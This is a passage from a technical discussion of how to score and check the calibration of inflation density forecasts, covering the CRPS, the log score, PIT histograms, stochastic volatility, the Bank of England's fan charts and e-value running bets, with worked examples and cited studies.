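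Mitchell and colleagues then forecast US GDP growth, not inflation, for 1993 to 2015. In one-quarter-ahead forecasts with financial conditions as a predictor, interpolating between standard quantile regressions gave an average log score 0.23 worse than the skewed t and a CRPS 1% better. A cruder method, which Korobilis had used for inflation forecasts in 2017, pools simulated draws of all the quantiles with equal weight. It was 0.81 worse than the skewed t on the log score and 2% better on the CRPS. Interpolating between quantile regressions with coefficients shrunk towards zero did best, beating the skewed t by 0.01 on the log score and by 2% on the CRPS. None of these differences was statistically significant. The quarters around the global financial crisis dominated the log scores, so Mitchell and colleagues put more weight on the CRPS.

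The log score is very sensitive to how the density is constructed. Suppose we keep Model A's nineteen quantiles from 5% to 95% and change only the shape of the distribution above the 95% quantile. With a normal tail, an outcome of 6% has a log score of 7.0. With a Student's t tail (four degrees of freedom) through the same 90% and 95% quantiles, the log score is 5.6. If the last 5% of probability is spread evenly between 4.1% and 5%, the density at 6% is zero and the log score is infinite. The CRPS is between 2.92 and 2.94 in all three cases. A log score computed from published quantiles therefore depends partly on the evaluator's assumption about the tail.

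This sensitivity appears only when an outcome falls far outside the grid. Mitchell and colleagues also tried Student's t and extreme-value tails for GDP growth, and their results changed little. Still, outcomes far outside the grid determine average log scores.

Simulated forecasts have a milder version of the same problem, because a sample of draws has no density until someone smooths it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) computed the log score from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the draws. This method is simple and stable, but it discards any skew or thick tails in the draws.

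### Empty bins

In surveys that ask for probabilities of inflation ranges, respondents often give some ranges a probability of zero. If inflation then lands in one of them, the log score is infinite, and so is the respondent's average score over the whole record.

Boero, Smith and Wallis (2011), in *Scoring rules and survey density forecasts*, studied two-year-ahead inflation forecasts from 36 quarterly rounds of the Bank of England's Survey of External Forecasters between 1998 and 2006. Four of the sixteen regular respondents received infinite log scores, on twelve forecasts in total. One of the four, the only regular respondent to answer every survey, often put all the probability into two bins, and five times inflation fell in a bin to which it had given zero probability.

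Yet the same forecaster ranked third of the sixteen on the ranked probability score, the version of the CRPS for binned forecasts. This score sums the squared differences between cumulative probabilities and outcomes at each bin's upper edge, so an outcome in an empty bin adds little to the score if the forecaster gave the next bin a high probability.

Replacing the zeros with a small probability does not solve the problem, because the score depends heavily on the value chosen. A probability of 1% gives a log score of 4.6, and 0.1% gives 6.9. For a forecaster with five such outcomes in 36 surveys, choosing one value over the other changes the average by 0.32, while the average log scores of the survey's combined forecast and the Bank's own forecast differed by 0.07. The respondents stated their probabilities in multiples of 5 or 10 points, so a reported zero could have stood for several different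 beliefs. Boero and colleagues set the log score aside for individual respondents.

Averaging across respondents put some probability in every bin, which made it possible to use both scores on the combined forecast. The combined forecast had a lower, and therefore better, ranked probability score than the Bank's forecast (0.566 against 0.596) and a lower log score (1.465 against 1.535), but neither difference was statistically significant.

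Statistical models can also give zero probability to outcomes that then occur. *Density forecast transformations* (2024) compared two ways of forecasting the distribution of annual-average inflation from 1986 to 2022. The benchmark gave zero probability to the actual outcomes of 2001 and 2011, so its average log score would be infinite. The CRPS could still be used to compare the methods, and the new method's CRPS was 0.91 times the benchmark's.

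### The case for each score

The best argument for the CRPS is that it gives credit for near misses. If inflation is 3.1%, a forecast concentrated on 3.0% is more useful to most people than one concentrated on 1.0%, even if both put almost no density at 3.1%. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) prefers the CRPS for this reason, and because it is less sensitive to outliers. The CRPS also works for quantiles, histograms, simulated draws and point forecasts without added assumptions about the tails.

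Du objects that the CRPS can give a better score to a forecast that ruled out the outcome than to one that did not. A forecast's CRPS is lowest, and so best, when the outcome falls at its median, even if the forecast gave no probability to values near it. Suppose a tariff dispute leaves two scenarios open. One forecaster gives half the probability to inflation between 0.5% and 1.5% and half to inflation between 3.5% and 4.5%. Another gives half to 2–3% and half to 5–6%. If inflation turns out to be 2.5%, the CRPS is 0.67 for the first forecaster, who had excluded that value, and 0.79 for the second, who had given the 2–3% range a 50% chance.

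The example shows a drawback of the CRPS, but its ranking can be defended. The forecaster with the better CRPS put no probability more than 2 points from the outcome, while the other put half of theirs at least 2.5 points away. Someone whose losses grow with the size of the forecast error may reasonably prefer the first forecast, but someone who has to prepare for specific scenarios will not.

Du also shows that a smooth change of variable never changes how the log score ranks forecasts, but may change how the CRPS ranks them. For instance, scoring the logarithm of the price level instead of the inflation rate could change the CRPS ranking, though it makes little difference at inflation rates of a few per cent. The scale of the errors matters more in practice. If a model's standard deviation is half what it should be, the expected penalty under the log score is the same in quiet and turbulent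 periods, whereas under the CRPS it doubles when the true standard deviation doubles, so turbulent years weigh more in the average.

The severity of the log score makes it good at exposing overconfident forecasts, according to *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011). When two forecasts are both too wide, though, it tends to favour the narrower one. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) warns that a few outliers can push the choice towards models with larger variances, even if these are worse for most observations. The CRPS is less sensitive to outliers when the forecasts are normal, but it too grows without limit as the outcome moves away from the forecast. When forecasts differ only in spread, one score can favour a forecast that is too narrow while the other favours one that is too wide.

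For quantile and survey forecasts, the CRPS is the safer main score because the log score would depend on a density the forecaster never supplied. For models that produce their own density, an evaluator should report both scores, since a large gap between them usually points to a few extreme outcomes or a badly shaped density.

### A published disagreement

The CRPS and the log score often agree on inflation data. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, they gave consistent rankings of four models for US inflation and for GDP growth. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) reports a case in which they disagree.

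Wu and Griffin forecast quarterly US inflation from 1961 to 2014, measured by the annual change in the GDP price index. They pooled four small models that used past inflation, some of which also used interest rates and unemployment. The pool tended to overpredict inflation, so they tried six corrections. Each passes its cumulative probabilities through a curve estimated from the pool's past errors. Five of the six improved the average log score, and none worsened the CRPS.

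The exception was a spline, a flexible curve, re-estimated each period from all past errors. It worsened the average log score from 0.166 to 0.211 (lower is better), though the difference was not statistically significant. It improved the CRPS by 0.003, from 0.159, which is about 2% and as large as any gain among the six methods.

The way the correction works suggests an explanation. It multiplies the pool's density at the outcome by the slope of the curve at that point, so the change in the log score depends only on the slope, whereas the CRPS depends on the curve's height. A wavy curve can have roughly the right height everywhere and still be too flat where some outcomes fall. Wu and Griffin suggest that the spline was too flexible for the sample, with 13 parameters estimated from at most 150 past quarters.

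The spline joint ranked best on the CRPS and worst on the log score. A simpler curve with two parameters improved the CRPS by the same 0.003 as the spline joint and improved the log score by 0.032, so the evaluator does not need to decide here which score matters more.

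## Comparing models that share a median and differ in spread

Models A, B and C have the same median, so they have the same pinball loss at the median. Scores that use the rest of the distribution can distinguish the models, but some are much more sensitive to a wrong spread than others.

### Expected scores when A is true

When the forecast and the truth are normal distributions with the same centre, the expected CRPS has a short formula, which follows from the earlier one for simulated draws. Let s be the forecast's standard deviation and v the true one. The gap between a draw and the outcome is then normal with variance s² + v². The gap between two draws, half of which the CRPS subtracts, is normal with variance 2s². A normal variable with mean zero has an average absolute value of √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

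expected CRPS = √(2(s² + v²)/π) − s/√π.

The expected log score is log s + ½ log(2π) + v²/(2s²). With v = 1, these formulas and the earlier pinball losses give the following expected scores.

| Score | A (s = 1) | B (s = 1.5) | C (s = 0.5) | B against A | C against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss, median | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.399 | same | same |
| Pinball loss, 5% or 95% quantile | 0.103 | 0.126 | 0.157 | 22% worse | 52% worse |
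| CRPS | 0.564 | 0.592 | 0.610 | 5% worse | 8% worse |
| Log score | 1.42 | 1.55 | 2.23 | 0.13 worse | 0.81 worse |

The last row gives differences because ratios of log scores depend on the unit of measurement. Measuring inflation in basis points instead of percentage points would add the same constant to every log score, which would change their ratios but not their differences.

All three models also have the same mean absolute error and root mean squared error (RMSE), so they would look equally good in a paper that reports only point-forecast accuracy.

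The CRPS responds only weakly to the difference in spread, because it depends mostly on the levels from 25% to 75%, where B's loss is less than 2% higher than A's. A smaller error, such as a standard deviation 10% too large or too small, raises the expected CRPS by about 0.25% and the loss at the 5% quantile by 1.2% to 1.5%.

The CRPS penalty for too little spread is also limited. A forecast that puts all its probability on 2.5% has an expected CRPS of 0.798, which is only 41% above that of the perfect forecast and the same as that of a forecast 2.8 times too wide. The forecast with no spread has nearly four times A's loss at the 5% quantile, and its log score is infinite.

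The log score penalizes C about six times as heavily as B. Model C's errors have a root mean square of two of its own standard deviations, and the log score squares errors measured in those units. For B, the squared term is smaller, and most of the penalty comes from the logarithm of its wider spread, which grows slowly.

The two scores can therefore rank a narrow and a wide model in opposite orders, even without outliers, data errors or odd tail shapes. Under the CRPS, a standard deviation of 0.60 is as bad as B's 1.5, while under the log score the equivalent is 0.73, so a model with a standard deviation of 0.65 would beat B on the CRPS and lose to it on the log score.

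### How large a bias costs the same

A 5% worse CRPS is hard to interpret without knowing what else would produce it. If a forecast has the right spread but a median that is b points too high, its expected CRPS exceeds A's by about 0.28b² for small b. Model B's excess is 0.028, which is equivalent to a bias of about 0.315 points, or 0.315 true standard deviations. For C the equivalent bias is 0.40 points. Under the log score the equivalent biases are larger, at 0.51 points for B and 1.27 for C.

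B and the biased forecast have the same expected CRPS, but their errors are in different parts of the distribution. The table shows their score ratios relative to A.

| Forecast | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: right median, standard deviation 50% too large | 1.22 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.05 |
| Biased: median 0.315 points too high, right spread | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

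The biased forecast scores about 5% worse than the true distribution at every quantile, while B is perfect at the median and more than 20% worse in the tails. B is therefore better for setting a baseline projection, but the biased forecast is better for estimating the chance of inflation above 4% or below 1%. Each of these probabilities is truly 6.7%, and B puts both at 15.9%. The biased forecast gives 11.8% for inflation above 4%. It understates the chance of inflation below 1%, at 3.5%, but its error is still smaller than B's.

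### A case from US inflation forecasts

Two of the models in Grob and colleagues' accuracy results come close to the running example. The US data are monthly and run from January 1960 to April 2025. The first 40% of the sample, up to February 1986, served only for training. From then on, Grob and colleagues re-estimated each model every month on all the data up to that month and issued new forecasts. They re-tuned settings such as the number of lags only when the training data had grown by another tenth of the full sample. This left 470 monthly forecasts to evaluate, and slightly fewer at the longer horizons.

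One of the simplest models is an ARIMA(1,1,0), which predicts the next change in inflation from the last one. The Bayesian vector autoregressions are among the more elaborate. They cover about twenty price, money, credit and interest-rate series and start from prior assumptions about the coefficients. The version below has a diffuse prior, so those assumptions carry little weight. Both models' forecasts are normal distributions, so the mean absolute error (MAE) is twice the median's pinball loss.

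| Months ahead | MAE, ARIMA | MAE, vector autoregression | Ratio | CRPS, ARIMA | CRPS, vector autoregression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.259 | 0.337 | 1.30 | 0.191 | 0.252 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.631 | 1.09 | 0.436 | 0.481 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 0.877 | 0.921 | 1.05 | 0.659 | 0.715 | 1.08 |
| 12 | 1.354 | 1.376 | 1.02 | 1.005 | 1.103 | 1.10 |

At one and three months the vector autoregression has a worse CRPS mainly because its point forecasts are worse. At twelve months its MAE is only 1.6% higher, but its CRPS is still 10% worse. In the biased forecast above, the median's loss and the CRPS both rose by 5%, so a 1.6% higher MAE should raise the CRPS by roughly 1.6%. The other 8% or so must come from the spread or shape of the distribution. Halving the standard deviation in model C worsens the CRPS by about the same amount, although the comparison is loose because inflation errors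 are not normal and the ARIMA model's own spread may be wrong.

The dynamic factor model, which condenses the predictors into a few common factors, matches the vector autoregression even more closely in MAE at twelve months (1.374 against 1.376), but its CRPS is lower (1.033 against 1.103). Changing the prior hardly helps, as all three Bayesian vector autoregressions have a CRPS of about 1.10 at this horizon.

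The CRPS alone cannot show whether the spread was too wide or too narrow, but Grob and colleagues' calibration tests suggest it was too narrow. The CRPS gap has no significance test, and because the twelve-month forecasts overlap, they provide far fewer independent observations than there are forecasts.

When a paper reports only the MAE and the CRPS, dividing the CRPS by the MAE gives a quick check on the spread. The expected ratio is 1/√2, or 0.71, for a normal forecast with the correct spread, 0.74 for model B, 0.76 for model C, and 1 for a forecast with no spread. At twelve months the ratio is 0.74 for the ARIMA model, 0.75 for the factor model and 0.80 for the vector autoregression. Errors with thick tails raise the lowest attainable ratio (to 0.75 for the Laplace distribution), so 0.74 does not indicate a fault. The check works best between models with nearly equal MAEs.

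### Adding stochastic volatility

A common cause of wrong spread is assuming that shocks to inflation always have the same typical size. US inflation was much more volatile in the 1970s than in the two decades after the mid-1980s. A model that averages over both periods will produce forecasts that are too narrow in the first and too wide in the second.

Stochastic volatility lets the variance of forecast errors change over time. The forecast error in period t is √λ_t times a standard normal shock, and log λ_t equals its previous value plus a random change. The model estimates the path of λ from the data, so its forecast distributions widen after a run of large errors and narrow after a run of small ones. Stochastic volatility mostly changes the spread and has little effect on the centre, so comparing the same model with and without it comes close to isolating the effect of spread.

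The cleanest such comparison is in *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Clark, 2009). Clark forecast US inflation, measured by the GDP price index, from the first quarter of 1985 to the third quarter of 2008, using only the data that forecasters had at the time. The simple inflation model predicts next quarter's rate as the average of the last four quarterly rates, with no coefficients to estimate. The versions with and without stochastic volatility therefore have the same centre, and their RMSEs differ by at most 0.2% at every horizon from one quarter to two years.

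The 70% intervals of the constant-variance version contained 86% to 88% of outcomes at horizons up to a year and 95.5% at two years, while those of the stochastic-volatility version contained between 65% and 70%. The constant-variance version was in effect a real example of model B, whose 70% interval would contain 88% of outcomes.

The log score also improved. Clark's log scores appear to be on twice the scale used here, judging by their size relative to the forecast errors. After halving, the inflation score fell from 1.47 to 1.39 at one quarter and from 1.16 to 1.10 at one year. Clark did not test these two differences but did test the same change in a vector autoregression estimated on twenty-year windows. In that model, point forecasts of inflation up to a year ahead were about equally accurate with and without stochastic volatility, and stochastic volatility improved the log score by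 0.05 to 0.11 depending on the horizon, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.07.

Shortening the estimation window is a simpler way to get part of this gain. Clark also estimated a constant-variance vector autoregression, once on all data since 1961 and once on only the latest twenty years. Its 70% intervals for next quarter's inflation contained 84% of outcomes with the full sample and 74% with the shorter one. A short window discards the volatile 1970s, but it adjusts slowly when volatility rises again.

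*The Macroeconomic Forecasting Performance of Autoregressive Models with Alternative Specifications* (Clark and Ravazzolo, 2012) extended the comparison to the financial crisis and the United Kingdom, and added the CRPS. Its inflation model is an autoregression on the past four quarters with estimated coefficients, so the centre of the forecast distribution can move a little when the volatility assumption changes. In the table below, the first two rows come from Clark and the others from Clark and Ravazzolo. Each ratio is the score with stochastic volatility divided by the score without it.

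| Inflation sample | Horizon | RMSE ratio | CRPS ratio | Improvement in log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1985–2008 | 1 quarter | 1.00 | not given | 0.08 |
| US, 1985–2008 | 1 year | 1.00 | not given | 0.06 |
| US, 1985–2011 | 1 quarter | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| US, 1985–2011 | 4 quarters | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| UK, 1990–2010 | 1 quarter | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| UK, 1990–2010 | 4 quarters | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.18 |

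The British rows are the most useful for judging spread because stochastic volatility did not improve the point forecasts there. It still improved the CRPS by 6% to 7% and the log score by nearly 0.2. Replacing model B with model A would improve the CRPS by 5% and the log score by 0.13, so an error in spread as large as B's is realistic for a constant-variance inflation model in this period. In the later US sample, some of the CRPS gain, especially at four quarters, comes from better point forecasts.

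Letting volatility change does not guarantee much better forecasts. GARCH, an older method that makes today's variance a fixed function of past errors and past variance, improved the CRPS of US inflation forecasts by only 1% to 2%. A third model allowed occasional sudden breaks in the coefficients and the volatility. Its one-quarter-ahead CRPS was 7% better than the constant-variance model's, but its log score was 0.17 worse, most likely because its distribution was much too narrow in a few quarters.

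Both studies cover a period that favoured stochastic volatility. Most of it was calm and followed a turbulent one, so the constant-variance models' forecast distributions were too wide for years. Stochastic volatility is a disadvantage when a calm period ends suddenly. Clark and Ravazzolo found that constant-variance vector autoregressions briefly had better log scores around the 2007–2009 recession, because the distributions from the stochastic volatility models had narrowed during the calm years and took several quarters to widen again.

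Their British GDP growth forecasts show how far the scores can diverge in such a period. At eight quarters ahead, adding stochastic volatility to the autoregression improved the CRPS by 8% but worsened the average log score by 2.87. In the sample that ended in 2007, it had improved the log score by 0.27, so an evaluator with only that data would have seen no sign of the problem. The log score did not collapse for British inflation forecasts, so the risk depends on the variable as well as the model.

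### Stochastic volatility against quantile regression

Stochastic volatility changes the width of a distribution, so it might do badly when the risks to inflation are lopsided. Quantile regression seems better suited to lopsided risks because it lets the 5% quantile move without the 95% quantile.

Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022), in *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, argue that this advantage is smaller than it looks. One tail of a symmetric distribution can also move much more than the other if the centre and spread change together. Suppose the forecast for inflation is normal with a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 1 point, and an energy shock raises the mean to 4.5% and the standard deviation to 2 points. The 5% quantile rises from 0.9% to 1.2%, and the 95% quantile rises from 4.1% to 7.8%. Upside risk increases sharply and downside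 risk barely changes, although both distributions are symmetric. If only the mean had changed, both quantiles would have risen by two points.

Carriero and colleagues tested the idea on quarterly US data, forecasting one and four quarters ahead. Their vector autoregressions with stochastic volatility covered GDP growth, unemployment, inflation in the GDP price index, the federal funds rate and an index of financial conditions. They used the pinball loss in the tails and a tail-weighted CRPS to compare these models with quantile regression. In their estimates, the upper quantiles of inflation varied more over time than the lower ones, as in the example. They found "little to distinguish" the two approaches on these scores. When they replaced the index of financial conditions with a measure of market turbulence, the vector autoregressions forecast tail risks better than quantile regression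 did.

Such a tie doesn't prove that inflation risks are symmetric around the forecast, because few observations fall near the extreme quantiles and two different models can easily score alike. Carriero and colleagues do not claim that it does. The tie does make it harder to justify quantile regression by arguing that volatility models cannot produce one-sided risks. *Quantile VARs and Macroeconomic Risk Forecasting* (2025) reports more favourable results for newer quantile models, but the gains are mostly in labour-market, interest-rate and exchange-rate series.

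### Separating location from spread

An evaluator can find out whether two sets of forecasts differ in centre or in spread by comparing their medians, then each quantile, and then the forecasts after shifting them to a common centre.

The medians of two models should be compared by their pinball loss or MAE, because equal RMSEs show only that the means are equally accurate. Two of the simple benchmarks in Grob and colleagues, a normal distribution around the recent average and a distribution made up of the recent inflation rates, have identical RMSEs at every horizon. At one month, the second has a 9% worse MAE and a 7% better CRPS than the first. Two models can also have equal losses but different medians, since one may be too high in the years when the other is too low. Plotting the two medians over time or computing the average distance between them will reveal this. If that distance is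 small next to the typical forecast error, the models share a median for practical purposes.

The ratios of the models' scores at each quantile help to identify the fault. A ratio near 1 at the median that rises towards both ends, as for model B, indicates a wrong spread. Similarly high ratios at all levels suggest a worse centre. A ratio that is high at only one end may be due to skewness, or to a wrong centre and a wrong spread that partly cancel at the other end.

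An evaluator who checks only interval coverage can miss that last combination. In one of Clark's vector autoregressions, the 70% interval for the federal funds rate two years ahead contained 70.5% of outcomes, but 27.3% fell below it and only 2.2% above. Clark's explanation is that the interval was probably both too wide and too high, and that these faults offset each other in the coverage rate.

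To recentre a forecast, the evaluator subtracts the forecast's median from each of its quantiles and adds the benchmark's median for the same date. The forecast then has the benchmark's median but keeps its own spread and shape, so any remaining difference between their scores comes from spread or shape.

Suppose a model has both faults from the earlier table, a median 0.315 points too high and a standard deviation of 1.5. Its expected CRPS is 0.614, which is 0.050 worse than A's. With its median moved to A's, it scores 0.592, so 0.028 of the gap is due to spread and the other 0.022 to location. These shares depend on which fault is corrected first, and correcting the spread first would attribute 0.028 to location and 0.022 to spread. The evaluator should calculate the shares in both orders and report the range, which will be narrow unless both faults are large.

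Recentring forecasts on the benchmark's median uses only information that was available when the forecasts were made, unlike recentring on the actual outcomes or on a model's average error over the whole test period.

Recentring can also mislead when the medians are far apart. Model A and the informed forecaster, who uses a signal and needs a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, are both calibrated. If the evaluator moves A's distribution to the informed forecaster's median, A's CRPS is 8% worse than the informed forecaster's, which wrongly suggests that A overstated its uncertainty. A's spread is right for its own, less accurate median, because a model with larger errors should have a wider distribution. When the first step shows a clear difference between the medians, the evaluator should therefore compare each model's spread with that model's own errors.

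## Checking calibration, overall and in the tails

An evaluator needs only the forecasts and the outcomes to compare a model's spread with its errors. The usual tool is the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability the forecast gave to inflation at or below the outcome. If inflation is 4%, the PIT is 0.93 for model A, 0.84 for B and 0.999 for C. The evaluator calculates one PIT for each forecast and plots them in a histogram.

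If the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The PIT is at or below 0.2 exactly when inflation is at or below the forecast's 20% quantile, which happens 20% of the time if the forecast is correct. The same holds at every other level, so histogram bars of equal width should be equally tall.

### Reading the histogram

The table shows the share of PIT values that would fall in each of five bars over a very long record. The last row is for the previous section's forecast, which is biased but has the right spread.

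| Forecast | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | flat |
| B (too wide) | 10% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 10% | hump |
| C (too narrow) | 34% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 34% | U |
| Median 0.315 points too high | 30% | 23% | 19% | 16% | 12% | downward slope |

Outcomes often land near or beyond the edges of C's narrow distribution, where the PIT is close to 0 or 1, so its histogram is U-shaped. They rarely reach the edges of B's wide distribution, so its histogram has a hump in the middle. The bars slope down when forecasts are too high, because most outcomes fall in the lower half of the distribution, and slope up when forecasts are too low.

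A U shape can also come from a bias that changes direction. If a forecast has the right spread but its median is 1 point too high in half the years and 1 point too low in the others, each outer bar holds 30% of the values. Widening the distribution would flatten the histogram without correcting the bias. Plotting the PIT values in date order will usually show whether the cause is a changing bias or a distribution that is too narrow.

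Short records produce uneven histograms even for perfect forecasts. With 40 independent forecasts, each of five bars should hold eight values, but anything from three to 13 is unremarkable. B's outer bars would hold about four each, which is within that range.

When a forecast is a set of possible values, the evaluator can use the rank of the outcome among them instead of the PIT. One benchmark in Grob and colleagues uses the 20 most recent monthly inflation rates as its forecast, so the outcome has 21 possible ranks. If the forecast were calibrated, inflation would have the lowest or highest rank in 2/21 of months, or 9.5%. In the United States, this happened in 28.5% of months at the one-month horizon and 51% at the twelve-month horizon.

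### Coverage of single quantiles and overlapping horizons

To check a single quantile, the evaluator counts how often inflation exceeds it. In 40 independent forecasts, inflation should exceed a correct 95% quantile twice on average, and it will do so five or more times with a probability of 4.8%. An evaluator who rejects the quantile after five or more exceedances would catch model C 93% of the time. As with intervals, too much spread is harder to detect, since even a correct quantile has no exceedances in 40 forecasts 13% of the time. That probability drops below 5% only with 59 or more forecasts.

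These calculations assume independent forecasts, but when horizons overlap, a single energy shock can push inflation above the 95% quantile for many months in a row. In a sample of 120 monthly forecasts made twelve months ahead, inflation should exceed a correct 95% quantile six times on average. If the exceedances were independent, twelve or more would occur in only 2% of such samples. In the extreme case where each exceedance lasts exactly a year, the sample amounts to ten independent outcomes, and twelve or more exceedances occur 40% of the time. A test that assumes independence would then reject good forecasts far too often.

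PIT values have the same problem. For a calibrated forecast made h months ahead, PIT values should be independent if they are at least h months apart, but may be dependent if they are closer. The evaluator can therefore split the record into h series of non-overlapping forecasts or use a test that allows for the dependence, though neither adds information.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

Most research on the calibration of central banks' inflation forecasts concerns the Bank of England. Its fan charts show two-piece normal distributions, which join halves of two normal curves so that one side can be wider than the other. The width is based on past forecast errors and the judgement of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee.

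Clements (2004), in *Evaluating the Bank of England Density Forecasts of Inflation*, tested the PIT values and checked the probabilities of the inflation ranges that mattered most under the committee's remit. Grob and colleagues list this as one of two studies from 2004 that found systematic miscalibration. Up to the end of 2003, the central forecasts were unbiased but the fans substantially overstated the uncertainty, as model B does. A likely reason is that British inflation was unusually steady after 1997, while the fans' width reflected errors from less steady years.

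The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005) gave a more favourable assessment, but cautioned that with so few fans it was hard to tell skill from luck. The committee had published fewer than thirty fans whose two-year-ahead forecasts could be checked, and they covered only a few separate two-year periods. All were for RPIX, an older index that excludes mortgage interest, because the committee had begun forecasting the CPI only in February 2004. With so little data, a fan that was moderately too wide could easily pass one test and fail another.

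In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) used a much longer record, from 2004 to the start of 2025. They compared the fan charts with quantile regressions that used past inflation, inflation expectations, labour-market tightness, credit spreads and oil prices. Their main test covers all horizons jointly and has three versions. One uses the worst result at any horizon, and the other two use weighted averages, one favouring short horizons and the other long horizons. For inflation, both the fan charts and the quantile regressions passed all three versions at the 5% level. For GDP growth, the fan charts passed only the version that favours short horizons, and the quantile regressions failed all three.

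The inflation fans pass even though the period includes the worst forecast errors in their history. According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021. But 21 years of quarterly fans give about 85 PIT values at each horizon, and about four of these should be above 0.95 even if the fans are perfectly calibrated. The surge adds a cluster of high values, which a test that allows for dependence treats as little more than one event. The size of the miss also has almost no effect, since the PIT is close to 1 whether inflation is 3 points above the forecast or 8. The pass therefore means that, on average over two decades, outcomes fell within the fans' ranges about as often as the stated probabilities implied, but it is weak evidence about how the fans perform in a crisis.

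In his 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke wrote that its fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations" and recommended retiring them. *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (Aikman and Barwell, 2026) summarises responses in which this proposal featured prominently. The Bank's 2026 evaluation of its forecasts covers their accuracy, bias and use of available information. These are properties of the central projection, so checking them would not reveal whether the fan is too wide or too narrow.

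### Testing as a running bet

Forecasters usually check calibration repeatedly as data arrive, and conventional tests do not account for this. A test at the 5% level wrongly rejects a calibrated forecast 5% of the time if the evaluator runs it once, on a date fixed in advance. An evaluator who repeats it every month and stops at the first rejection will eventually reject even a perfectly calibrated forecast.

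E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the forecast is calibrated, and it can be understood as the payout of a fair bet. For example, a sceptic might start with €1 and bet all their money each month that the PIT values are not uniform. The sceptic names an alternative distribution for the next PIT, and their money is multiplied by that distribution's density at the PIT that occurs. A density averages exactly 1 over a uniform variable, so the sceptic cannot expect to make money if the forecast is calibrated.

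Suppose the sceptic thinks the forecast is too narrow and bets on a U-shaped density, the beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5. A PIT of 0.5 would cut the stake to 64% of its value, and a PIT of 0.99 would multiply it by 3.2. Grob and colleagues fit the beta distribution each month to the PIT values seen so far, so the bet adapts to any fault that has appeared. They place no bets on the first ten forecasts because the estimates would be unreliable.

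At the one-month horizon, the sceptic's capital is the product of all the payouts so far. If the forecast is calibrated, the probability that the capital ever reaches €100 is at most 1%, no matter how often anyone checks it. An evaluator can therefore reject the forecast as soon as the capital reaches €100, and the rejection stands even if the capital later falls.

The best possible alternative density, evaluated at the PIT, equals the true density of the outcome divided by the forecast's density. If the sceptic bets with it each time, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by the forecast's expected log score penalty. That penalty is 0.81 for model C and 0.13 for model B. A sceptic who knew the truth would typically need about six forecasts to turn €1 into €100 against C, and about 36 against B. A real sceptic has to learn first how the forecasts are wrong and will need more.

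At longer horizons the payouts overlap, so Grob and colleagues split the forecasts into h separate series, bet on each and average the capital. The €100 rule no longer applies directly to this average. A valid alternative is to average the highest capital reached by each series, which must come to about €675 for a 1% test at twelve months. The euro-area record has only about 14 forecasts per series at this horizon, so the test can easily miss moderate faults.

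### Inflation models under continuous monitoring

Grob and colleagues compared the running bets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the whole sample. This test measures the largest gap between the share of PIT values below a level and the level itself. The table gives results for one-month-ahead forecasts from three of the models.

| Region | Model | Full-sample p-value | Highest capital from €1 |
|---|---|---|---|
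| United States | ARIMA | 0.26 | €18,000 |
| United States | Dynamic factor model | 0.10 | €97,000 |
| United States | Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.40 | €2 × 10²⁷ |
| Euro area | ARIMA | 0.52 | €200 |
| Euro area | Dynamic factor model | 0.82 | €19 million |
| Euro area | Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.23 | €3 × 10²² |
| Switzerland | ARIMA | 0.11 | €1.40 |
| Switzerland | Dynamic factor model | 0.06 | €1.40 |
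| Switzerland | Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.86 | €200 |

The full-sample test rejects none of the nine forecasts at the 5% level, while the running bet rejects seven at the 1% level.

The failures were concentrated in a few episodes. The capital bet against the Bayesian vector autoregressions rose most during the financial crisis in the United States (at every horizon) and the inflation surge in the euro area. For one of the three euro-area versions, it passed the threshold at the three-month horizon by mid-2021. At six months, the highest values for the three versions were between 10⁷⁰ and 10⁷⁹. In Switzerland, these models had no detectable fault at three months but were clearly overconfident at twelve.

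The US factor model's one-month-ahead distributions were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. These opposite faults largely cancelled out, leaving a nearly flat histogram for the whole period. The bet against the model gained in the 1990s and then lost money, because the sceptic was still betting that the distributions were too wide. Capital can therefore fall because the fault has changed, even though the forecasts are still miscalibrated. The simple ARIMA model also did worse than its full-sample result suggests, with most of the evidence against its US forecasts coming from the 1990s.

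A few extreme misses can dominate the running bet, as they dominate the log score. With the U-shaped density above, a PIT of 0.999 multiplies the stake by 10 and a PIT of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ multiplies it by about 32,000, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test treats the two almost alike. A value of 10²⁷ therefore does not mean that a model is usually bad, and an evaluator should check which months produced the gains.

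The bet can also miss obvious faults. In the euro area, inflation fell outside the range of the latest 20 rates in 46% of months, compared with the 9.5% expected from a calibrated forecast, yet the capital never rose above €1, so the PIT or rank histogram is still needed alongside the bet. At longer horizons, the two tests also disagree because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-values treat overlapping forecasts as independent and so overstate the evidence against calibration.

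### Calibration in the tails

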